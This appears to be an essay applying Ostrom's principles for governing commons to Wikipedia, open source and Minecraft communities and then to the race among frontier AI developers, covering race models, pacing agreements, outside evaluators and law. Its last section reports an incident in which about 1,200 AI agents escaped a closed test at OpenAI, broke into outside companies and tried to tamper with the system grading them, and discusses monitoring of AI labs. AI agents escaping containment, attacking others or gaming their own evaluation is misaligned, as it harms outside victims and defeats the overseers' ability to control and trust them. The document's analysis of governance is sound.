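Yin and colleagues compared 204 projects that had graduated with 49 that had retired. They trained a language model to search 1.2 million emails for sentences that stated a rule or norm, and found more of them in the graduates' emails. They thought successful groups might work harder at governing themselves. But the graduates were also larger and sent more email of every kind, and about a third of the sentences the model picked out in a test did not state a rule or norm.

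The later paper *Do We Run How We Say We Run?* (Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues, 2023) points the other way. It examined 208 incubator projects and found that they did not spend the most effort on the topics where Apache had the most rules. Adopting Apache's policies on those topics also made little difference to whether a project graduated, which is surprising because Apache decides which projects graduate. This study and the earlier one may be compatible, since a group can benefit from arguing over how to run itself without benefiting from having many rules. Cleaver found a similar gap in Nkayi between official committees and actual practice.

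### When a group needs more rules

Minecraft is a video game in which players build things in shared worlds, many of them hosted on servers run by amateurs. A server's memory and processing power are subtractable, since each extra player can slow the game for the rest. Frey and Sumner (2018), in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, contacted 370,000 servers over two years and had enough information to analyse 5,216. They measured success by the number of regulars, players who returned at least once a week for a month. Fewer than 5 per cent of the servers ever had more than four regulars.

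Administrators could install small programs that worked as rules, for example by stopping theft or recording who had changed what. Servers meant for more players had more of these programs. Servers with more rules also had more regulars, but only among the larger servers. Frey and Sumner thought rules helped large groups cope with crowding, though they acknowledged that administrators may instead add rules after the crowd arrives.

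They found that larger servers relied more on rules that gave the administrator power. They also argued that communities benefit from a strong administrator, but those rules had no significant association with success. Unlike a farmer, who cannot move his field to another canal, a player can easily leave a bad administrator for another server.

*Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025) notes that Wikipedia began under the informal leadership of its co-founder Jimmy Wales and later moved to community management. By 2007 its editors were following hundreds of rules that the software did not impose. One, for example, required other editors to review an article before it could join the list of the site's best. The rules apply to experts too. When the novelist Philip Roth tried to correct an account of the origin of his own book, an administrator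 replied that the site required secondary sources, according to *Who Killed Wikipedia*.

Growth can also entrench the people in charge. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, Shaw and Hill studied 683 wikis, websites that their readers can edit, and found that power became more concentrated as the wikis grew. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) cites other research in which growing wikis became more closed to newcomers.

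### From a warning to a block

If somebody replaces a paragraph of a Wikipedia article with an insult, the site lists the change publicly and alerts editors who follow that page. A program may undo the change within seconds. Otherwise a volunteer can restore the old version with a few clicks, so repairing the damage takes little longer than causing it.

The volunteer then leaves a warning on the offender's discussion page, using one of English Wikipedia's four standard levels. At the first level, the volunteer assumes the offender made a mistake and explains how to edit properly. At the fourth, the volunteer warns that another offence may lead to a block. If the offender continues, the volunteer reports them to the administrators, experienced editors whom the community has chosen. A first block often lasts about a day, and later ones last longer. Administrators can skip these steps for an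 account that exists only to do damage.

A blocked user can normally still appeal on his own discussion page. A different administrator decides the appeal, and the most difficult disputes can go to an elected arbitration committee. The procedure combines monitoring by users (principle 4), escalating penalties (5) and an easy way to settle disputes (6). Almost all of it happens in public, but it is hard to tell from the record how much the warnings achieve, since many vandals might have stopped anyway.

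Editors can also temporarily close a page to some users. According to *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024), the English edition has six types of page protection and the German edition four, and protection was central to maintaining English articles about the war between Russia and Ukraine. Boundaries also differ between editions. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022) reports that most editions let people edit without an account, but the Portuguese one does not.

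Wikipedia's self-governance depends on its administrators. Between about 2011 and 2020, a small group of them took over the Croatian edition, introduced far-right bias and blocked editors who objected. The same people controlled monitoring, penalties and appeals. The Serbian edition, similar in size and age, largely avoided this. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) attributes the difference partly to the Croatian editors' preference for personal, informal authority over formal rules, although this rests on interviews about only a few editions. Because the local institutions no longer worked, the nested layers of governance mattered, and editors from Wikipedia's other editions and sister projects eventually helped to remove the group's leading figure.

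### Licences instead of fences

Open-source communities let anyone use a program and propose changes to it, but only developers with "commit rights" can accept changes into the official version. The boundary in principle 1 therefore separates the people who make decisions from everyone else.

Some licences protect the code against enclosure. In the 1980s the programmer Richard Stallman wrote one that lets anyone copy and alter a program, but requires anyone who distributes an altered version to publish its code on the same terms. He called this copyleft. Wikipedia's licence has a similar condition, though many open-source licences do not.

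Anyone who dislikes a project's leaders can also copy its code and continue the work elsewhere, which is known as forking. This leaves the original code intact, whereas a fishing fleet may leave a ground empty when it moves on. Forking can still divide the contributors, and the original project usually keeps its name and much of its audience, so leaving is harder than the licence terms alone would make it.

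Even so, the threat of a breakaway project can restrain people in charge. In 2002 many of Spanish Wikipedia's editors left to start their own encyclopedia, partly because they feared advertising, and Wikipedia has never carried any. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a popular database, dropped its open-source licence. Within days, developers backed by Amazon, Google and others launched a rival based on the last open version. Redis offered an open-source licence again in May 2025, probably in part because of the competition.

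### Crawlers and machine-written reports

AI companies use programs called crawlers to collect text and images for training their models. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, reported that the bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of crawlers. Automated programs made about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. A page view by a program was therefore about three and a half times as likely to be expensive as one by a person. People tend to read popular pages, which the foundation stores on servers near readers. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which cost more to serve because they have to come from its main data centres.

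In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year. It blamed social media's popularity, as well as search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's text. The estimate depends on how well the foundation can tell people from programs that imitate them. If the fall is real, it threatens the supply of volunteers and donations, because both come from readers.

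AI companies need Wikipedia to stay accurate, so they have more of a stake in its future than a roving fleet has in a fishing ground. But each can leave the others to pay for it. The Wikimedia Foundation sells large companies a fast, reliable supply of its data, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its customers. This arrangement follows proportionality (principle 2B) because the heaviest users contribute more. The articles remain free, however, so a company can refuse to pay and keep crawling unless the foundation identifies it and slows it down, which requires monitoring (principle 4).

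Smaller projects have put up barriers (principle 1). Some now make each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before a page loads, which takes very little computing for a reader but a lot for a crawler that requests millions of pages. In March 2025 an administrator at GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, said that its site had received about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours and that only 3 per cent had passed the test.

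Language models also put pressure on maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, and his project paid rewards for reports of security flaws. He wrote that fewer than 5 per cent of the reports in 2025 described a real flaw, compared with more than 15 per cent in earlier years. If a report has a 1 per cent chance of earning $1,000, it earns $10 on average, which is worth a minute with a language model but not an afternoon's work. A maintainer may then need hours to show that the report is wrong.

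Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, so senders no longer benefited without contributing anything (principle 2B). It also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who sent worthless reports. This is much harsher than a graduated sanction (5), but a mild first penalty would do little to deter a stranger who can return under another name. Wikipedia's editors faced a similar problem with machine-written articles. In August 2025 they changed their own rules (3) to let administrators delete the most obvious ones without the usual week of discussion.

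AI tools can also help maintainers. In September 2025 Stenberg praised a researcher whose AI-assisted search had led to about 50 fixes in curl. But someone has to check and fix the real flaws these tools find, so more accurate tools could still leave maintainers with more work.

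## What kind of dilemma the AI race is: diagnosis with Ostrom's frameworks

The companies whose crawlers burden Wikipedia are also racing one another to build the most capable AI models, and several governments want their own companies to win. Whether Ostrom's conditions could hold among them depends partly on what resource they share. The fishers at Alanya obviously shared fish, but what AI developers share is disputed, and scholars who apply Ostrom's work to AI often disagree because they have different resources in mind. Ostrom's work includes two frameworks for describing a situation before prescribing rules for it.

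### Seven parts, seven kinds of rule

The Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework centres on the "action situation", in which people's separate choices together produce an outcome. An action situation has seven parts, the same ones needed to define a game in game theory, and a different type of rule affects each part. Physical conditions and the community's character also shape what happens.

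| Part | Rules that act on it | On a Valencian canal | Among frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Boundary: who may enter or leave | Farmers whose land the canal serves | Firms with enough money, chips and staff |
| Positions | Position: which roles exist | Irrigator, guard, syndic | Developer, chip supplier, outside tester, regulator |
| Actions | Choice: what each may or must do | Open the gate in turn, waste no water | Train, test, delay, release or withhold a model |
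| Information | Information: what people must or may tell | Neighbours see one another's gates | Firms know their own models far better than their rivals' |
| Control | Aggregation: how decisions combine | Syndics judge disputes together | One firm can go ahead alone |
| Costs and benefits | Payoff: who gains and pays | Fines, fees and water | Large gains for the leader, risks spread widely |
| Outcomes | Scope: which results the rules cover | Sharing water and upkeep | Mostly tests and release, seldom the pace of development |

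Control is the part of the AI race that differs most from a village irrigation system. A farmer who takes water before his turn harms the farms downstream, but one reckless AI developer could endanger everyone, however careful the others are.

Governments both make rules for the firms on their territory and compete through those firms for economic and military advantage. Chatham House (2026) concluded that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* adds that most states hesitate to regulate strictly because they fear driving innovation elsewhere.

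Ostrom treated rule-making as an action situation of its own. In AI, each firm writes its own safety policy and each government makes its own laws, but no body can bind all the leading developers. Policymakers also have limited insight into how firms identify and manage risks, according to an international report cited in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026).

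### The blank in the checklist

The SES framework starts with the resource, separating the resource system, such as coastal waters, from the units people take from it, such as fish. It then adds the users and the governance system, and places all four in a wider economic, political and ecological setting.

In a 2009 article in *Science*, Ostrom identified ten variables that often affect whether users organise. Several favour organisation among AI developers, who are few, have a great deal at stake and understand the technology better than anyone else. Other variables make it harder for them to organise. Users organise more readily when they can predict how the resource will respond, but developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do. Users also organise more readily when they share norms and are free to make their own rules, but American and Chinese firms answer to rival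 governments. And users seldom put effort into new rules until they notice that something is becoming scarce.

The first two entries are the hardest to fill in. If AI development is a commons, it is unclear what the system is and what its users take out.

### Five candidates

de Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI will be developed with adequate safety measures only through collective action. The table applies Ostrom's two tests for a common-pool resource to five things that AI developers might be said to share.

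| Candidate | Does use deplete it? | Can anyone keep users out? | Closest type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public trust | Yes, if people judge all developers together | Hardly | Common-pool resource |
| Margin of safety | Yes, when capabilities outpace safety research | Hardly | Common-pool resource |
| Data | Copying does not, but hosting and upkeep can run short | Often, with licences and technical barriers | Mixed |
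| Computing power and energy | Yes | Yes, owners and utilities can refuse | Private good |
| Open models | No | Not after release | Public good |

Public trust is the most familiar of these, since chemical firms and nuclear utilities have already had to protect a shared reputation. But if people can tell AI developers apart, a scandal at one firm may send customers to its rivals. Trust is also a poor stand-in for safety, because a firm can preserve it for a while by hiding an accident.

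The margin of safety is closer to what worries people about the race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, a developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built or deployed, and its safety range is the most capable AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer stays safe only while its safety range is above its capability frontier.

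Suppose the range starts 4 units above the frontier, the frontier advances by 1 unit a year, and safety research extends the range by half a unit a year. The margin then lasts eight years. If racing doubles the speed of the frontier, the margin lasts less than three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that racing also gives each generation of AI systems half as long to help with safety research before a newer one replaces it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would draw money and effort away from that research and encourage secrecy.

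In Carlsmith's model, each developer has its own margin. That margin becomes shared only if one developer's advance pushes the others to hurry, or if one developer's disaster harms everybody. Developers would then need both kinds of rule that Ostrom found on canals, appropriation rules to limit the pace and provision rules to make everyone contribute to safety research. This research is closer to a public good, at least when developers publish it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) starts from that view, and warns that calling safety everyone's responsibility must not let the leading firms and states escape theirs.

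Nobody can measure the safety margin, which is a serious weakness. A fisheries commission can set a total catch in tonnes, but safety has no accepted unit. Wallsten found that "AI safety" has at least four meanings, including research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, tests for dangerous abilities, and the reliability of products already in use. He concluded that for AI development "we don't yet know what, if anything, to govern".

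Computing power is depletable, since a chip training one model can't train another at the same time, but its owner can easily refuse to share it. That makes it a private good, though a government can turn it into a commons by paying for a pool of it and admitting a defined group, as American and European programmes for researchers do. Power grids are similar, because a utility can refuse to connect a new data centre. Some proposals use computing power to enforce rules in the AI race, because a supplier can easily cut off a developer that breaks them.

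Open models, whose files anyone can download, are the reverse. Copies don't run out, and Wallsten described their spread as permanent. Any danger from misuse would come from too many copies. A company that rents out a model over the internet, however, can shut out people who don't pay.

### A race with one winner

Most formal work on the AI race does not start from a shared resource. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal publication 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weak team can catch up by cutting precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

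A team earns 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

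*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*),

with a maximum of 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because each expects to win less often. A team with four rivals will probably lose, so its own carelessness will probably make no difference, but cutting precautions improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

The table gives the probability of disaster from the model's formulas when *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

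| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because teams can see how close the race is. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by *Δ*. The second-place team can overtake only by accepting a safety level more than *Δ* below the leader's, which is worth doing unless the leader has already lowered its own safety to *Δ*/*e*. A close rival therefore forces the leader to take risks, and two exactly equal teams take no precautions.

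Neither result always holds. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With *μ* = 10, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. At low enmity, teams can also be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. Reducing enmity always helps in this model. With five teams, *μ* = 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, halving *e* lowers the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. The fur-seal treaty worked in a similar way, by giving Japan and Canada a share of other countries' harvest.

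### How a race differs from a pasture

In Ostrom's laboratory commons, too, more players meant more overuse, but they shared the yield and could recover from a bad round in the next, whereas the AI race has only one prize and one round. If the first offence can be a disaster, graduated sanctions would have to apply to smaller breaches, such as skipping a test, long before anyone finishes the race.

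Racing can have several causes, and only some resemble a commons problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, a danger that falls partly on others, and the contest for the prize. Impatience would affect even a developer with no rivals, just as the owner of a slow-growing fishing ground might sell the whole stock. Ostrom's work addresses the shared danger most directly. The contest may need a different remedy, such as dividing the prize.

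The kind of dilemma also depends on whom a disaster would harm. In *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race over many rounds, careless developers move faster but risk only their own gains, so there is no shared danger to govern. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead assumes that a catastrophe would hurt every player, whoever caused it, and finds that players race no matter how large the harm would be.

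Suppose, for illustration, that the first to deploy gains 10, and that deployment carries a 20 per cent risk of a loss of 100 to everyone. If I deploy first, I expect 10 − 20 = −10. If my rival does, I expect −20. Deploying first leaves me better off by 10, and would do so even if the loss were 1,000, because my expected loss is the same whoever deploys. But this comparison assumes that somebody will deploy. If my restraint would persuade my rival to hold back, I should compare −10 with 0, and waiting is better. The conditional cooperators in Ostrom's villages made that second comparison, which is why their neighbours' behaviour mattered so much to them.

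### What should rivals know about each other?

Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race seems to conflict with Ostrom's fourth principle, monitoring. The farmers she studied kept the rules partly because they could see others keeping them, but in the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about one another.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the race model deals with knowledge of capability, *c*, while Ostrom's monitors mainly provided knowledge of compliance. In the model, that would mean seeing whether a rival had kept to an agreed level of *s*, but the teams have no such agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust when teams need to reach an agreement.

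Five teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 have good reason to agree to take full precautions. Each would then have a 20 per cent chance of building a working AI, compared with less than 7 per cent if they race with full knowledge of one another's capabilities. But after agreeing, they may then learn that one team trails the leader by 0.3. That team is certain to lose if it keeps its word. If it secretly lowers its safety to just under 0.7, it wins and has almost a 70 per cent chance of success. Learning the teams' capabilities therefore gives it a reason to cheat, and the others can catch it in time only if they know whether it is complying.

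In practice the two are hard to separate. A test that shows whether a model could help someone make a weapon also shows how capable the model is. Outside inspectors could see everything and tell rivals only whether a developer had kept the agreement, but the rivals would have to trust the inspectors.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues concluded. This may be because developers who agree to limit their pace need to monitor each other's capabilities, since a firm that has moved too far ahead has broken the agreement.

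### Three diagnoses, three resources

Garrido-Merchán applied Ostrom's eight principles to five layers of AI: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests), and energy. The resulting taxonomy has 40 positions, one for each pairing of a principle with a layer. These positions are used to classify arrangements such as data trusts, in which a trustee manages pooled data for the people it came from. Garrido-Merchán drew on published evidence about such arrangements and identified ten recurring types.

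Garrido-Merchán's catalogue defines a commons broadly, as a resource that a group makes decisions about together. On this view, how easily the resource can be depleted affects only how hard the commons is to sustain. But most of the examples involve people who set out to share something, so they provide little evidence about rivals who would rather not share. The catalogue's layers don't include public trust or the margin of safety. Like Ostrom's case histories, the catalogue can't show how often commons succeed.

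Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, studied firms in which people and AI agents may pursue their own aims at the organisation's expense. He called Ostrom's principles "alignment operators", meaning institutional mechanisms that change how people and AI agents interact so that they benefit from cooperating. The numbers that put these mechanisms into effect are "alignment parameters". In Ostrom's game of two herders, for example, the fine for overgrazing would be one such parameter. With perfect inspectors, any fine above 1 unit leaves each herder better off showing restraint.

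Harré's main tool is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. It divides a change in average performance into selection between groups and selection within them:

*w̄*Δ*π̄* = Cov(*w*ᵍ, *π*ᵍ) + E[Cov(*w*ᵢ, *π*ᵢ)].

Here *π* is performance and *w* is fitness, roughly how much a person, AI agent or group expands its influence. Suppose performance is measured by cooperation. If cooperative teams grow faster, which adds 0.04 to average cooperation, but selfish members get ahead within each team, which subtracts 0.05, cooperation declines. If penalties for selfish behaviour reduce the loss to 0.03, cooperation spreads. Harré adds separate terms for AI agents and for their interactions with people.

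The framework is mainly a theoretical synthesis, illustrated with case studies. It also fits a firm better than an industry. Managers can impose rules on a department, and competition between firms can reward those whose departments cooperate. In a race, however, competition may reward the firm that cuts its safety tests. Good rules inside each developer could therefore leave the race between developers as dangerous as before.

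*In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Olugbade, 2025) compares the approaches of the United States, China and the European Union and applies Ostrom's principles along with a separate framework for large-scale collective action, according to a company's summary of the article (OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*). According to the same summary, the article treats global AI governance as a common good because any of the three can try to shape it, but if one dominates, it excludes the others. It recommends several linked institutions rather than a single world authority, with agreed monitoring and graduated sanctions.

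Dominance is an odd resource because holding back does not create more of it. Fishers who hold back this year, by contrast, can all benefit from having more fish to divide later. If the three powers cared only about influence over AI, one could gain only at another's expense, and Ostrom's principles would give them little reason to cooperate. They have a common interest only if the struggle also damages something they all need, such as the margin of safety.

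In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) disputes that rivalry is the right starting point. He argues that many different forums are converging on how to apply AI to shared problems. But cooperation on how AI is used can coexist with a race to build the most capable models.

The same institution can look beneficial or harmful depending on which resource is being analysed. If universities and small countries pool their computing power to train a large model, the pool would be a working commons under Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy. But if the pool lets another team join the race for the most capable AI, the model of Armstrong and colleagues implies that the extra team makes a disaster more likely in most circumstances.

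## Can the conditions hold among AI firms and states? The record and the debate

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped from a closed test at OpenAI. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system grading them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. By December, one leading developer had given outside evaluators desks in its offices, another had promised to do the same, and six companies had signed a safety accord with the American president. These steps are the first real evidence on whether rivals in AI can govern themselves, although most are only weeks old.

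### Who is inside the boundary

The six signatories were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI alone dominated the frontier. A group this small can easily keep track of its members, as Ostrom's first principle requires, and few newcomers can afford the chips needed to join it.

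The boundary around the technology is much weaker. Anyone can download an open model, and in late 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones. Wallsten noted that Chinese start-ups had built two prominent open models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, at a low reported cost. Theft could narrow the gap further. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thought it entirely possible that the Chinese government was already copying American companies' model weights, the files that contain a trained model. If the leaders held back for six months, outsiders could use the time to catch up, much as visiting boats took the shellfish that the divers of Puerto Peñasco had left to grow.

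American developers don't agree on whether to close this gap. In July many of them signed a letter defending open models. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed. Anthropic published its own position, in which it denied ever having sought a ban on open models but called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers).

### What the developers have agreed to

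Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices, but it does not limit what its members build.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the attack, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that they were not asking for an immediate slowdown but wanted the tools in case one became necessary.

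In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for limiting the pace of AI development. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the July attack could take over much of the internet. He proposed that each company admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

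OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse of a released model, but it would not have stopped the July attack, which began inside a company's own test.

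Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, welcomed the White House accord at the end of September as "a significant positive step". The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee, but it sets no limit on the pace of development.

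In Ostrom's terms, the companies have accepted provision rules for safety but no appropriation rule for how fast each may advance. The whaling countries also found that kind of rule the hardest to agree on.

Anthropic has tried some limits alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements, including a waiting period before a company may use a powerful new model to help build the next one. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend.

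### Six evaluators in the building

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can object in public without revealing what was cut.

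Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

Critics doubt that these monitors are numerous or independent enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw the access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI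 companies.

Evaluators' financial ties raise similar doubts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. The payments are about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue, so the firm as a whole would hardly depend on them, though the unit doing the work might.

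Ostrom's monitors were often neighbours of the people they watched, so social ties alone would not have troubled her. But those monitors had a stake in catching cheats or answered to people who did. METR's staff have no such stake in Anthropic's rivals, and no rival can dismiss them. However, unlike the inspectors on Soviet whaling ships, they can publish their findings, so a rival could learn from them that Anthropic was keeping its word.

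A published report is useful to rivals only if it is hard to fake. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the candour of existing risk reports, some of which embarrassed the companies that wrote them. But he could not see how a law could require such reports without letting a reluctant company comply by publishing an empty one.

Studies of earlier promises are not encouraging. In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Wallsten cites research showing that compliance varied widely and was related to when a company signed. He also cites the 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which the best of seven companies received a C+ and none scored above D for planning against existential dangers. These grades partly reflect what the institute thinks companies ought to do, so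 a low grade does not always mean that a company broke a promise.

Companies have disclosed some serious incidents, but the July attack was hard to hide because it had outside victims. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names Modal Labs as a second company that OpenAI's agents broke into. If agents misbehaved only on their developer's own computers, the public would have to rely on the developer or its evaluators to report it.

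### What a broken promise costs

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards. Under the new policy, Wallsten explains, it would delay development only if it was the leading developer and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Anthropic openly gave competitive pressure as a reason for the change.

This looks like the conditional cooperation that Ostrom described, since Anthropic's rivals had not bound themselves in the same way. But Ostrom's villagers knew beforehand that their neighbours' restraint was conditional. Anthropic had presented its promise as unconditional, and it did not need anyone's consent to change the rule.

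The change does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Seven months later, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described the company as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row and preparations underway to sell shares to the public. Anthropic may have lost some trust among researchers and officials, which is harder to measure. It may also have suffered so little because it announced the change, and customers or recruits might punish a secret breach more severely.

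Companies can learn from changing their rules. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that early commitments should be rough, like the first version of a product, and that companies should keep revising them. But a company can describe any retreat as a revision, so someone outside the company has to judge whether the new rule protects people better or is just easier to keep.

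The penalties available elsewhere vary enormously.

| Arrangement | Main duties | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy | Whatever the company has written | Criticism |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside auditor, board oversight | None in law |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
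| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Amodei's proposed law | Five elements, including evaluators and a waiting period | The government could block training or release |

California's arrangement is the closest to Ostrom's, because the developer writes its own framework and the state can punish it for violating that framework. But the developer can write a cautious document for the state and make its more ambitious promises elsewhere. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has one framework for the California law and a separate policy of its own.

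A fine of $1 million is tiny for a company this size, while a European fine on a company with a turnover of €50 billion could reach €1.5 billion. Even a small Californian fine could serve as a warning, as the fines at Castellón did, if officials imposed it quickly and publicly. The act gave the European Commission the power to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, so there is little experience with such fines yet.

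### The right to organise

American competition law challenges the right that Ostrom's seventh principle protects, at least for the rule that matters most.

Under the Sherman Act, courts weigh the benefits of some agreements between competitors against their harms. Others, such as price-fixing and plain limits on output, are illegal whatever the reasons for them. Holland & Knight warned that a pact to slow AI development could fall into the second group. Good intentions offer little protection, as an engineers' society found in 1978 when the Supreme Court rejected its argument that a ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe.

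The law is easier on companies that "jointly invest in safety research while independently determining" how fast they develop their products, in Holland & Knight's words. In Ostrom's terms, it favours provision rules over appropriation rules. An agreement that every model with a dangerous ability must pass certain tests before further development lies somewhere between the two. An existing statute on joint research offers only partial protection, so Amodei has asked for government mediation or a waiver.

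A law limiting every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need an agreement with one another. West Basin's pumpers had a similar advantage. Their cut in pumping restricted output, but a judge had ordered it.

The White House has so far given companies recognition without such powers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories chose no common auditor or testing method. They met officials on 3 December and accepted deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each must form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. A federal AI task force must report on the technology's risks and opportunities at about the same time. Crowell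 & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the report is due 120 days after Donald Trump announced the task force on 4 October.

Even less is in place between states. In September the United States and China took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither government can use it to check whether the other is showing restraint.

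### The case for self-governance

Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, worried that early regulation could be badly designed because nobody yet understood the risks well. The research needed to understand them, he feared, might take decades. He thought companies could start sooner and correct their mistakes.

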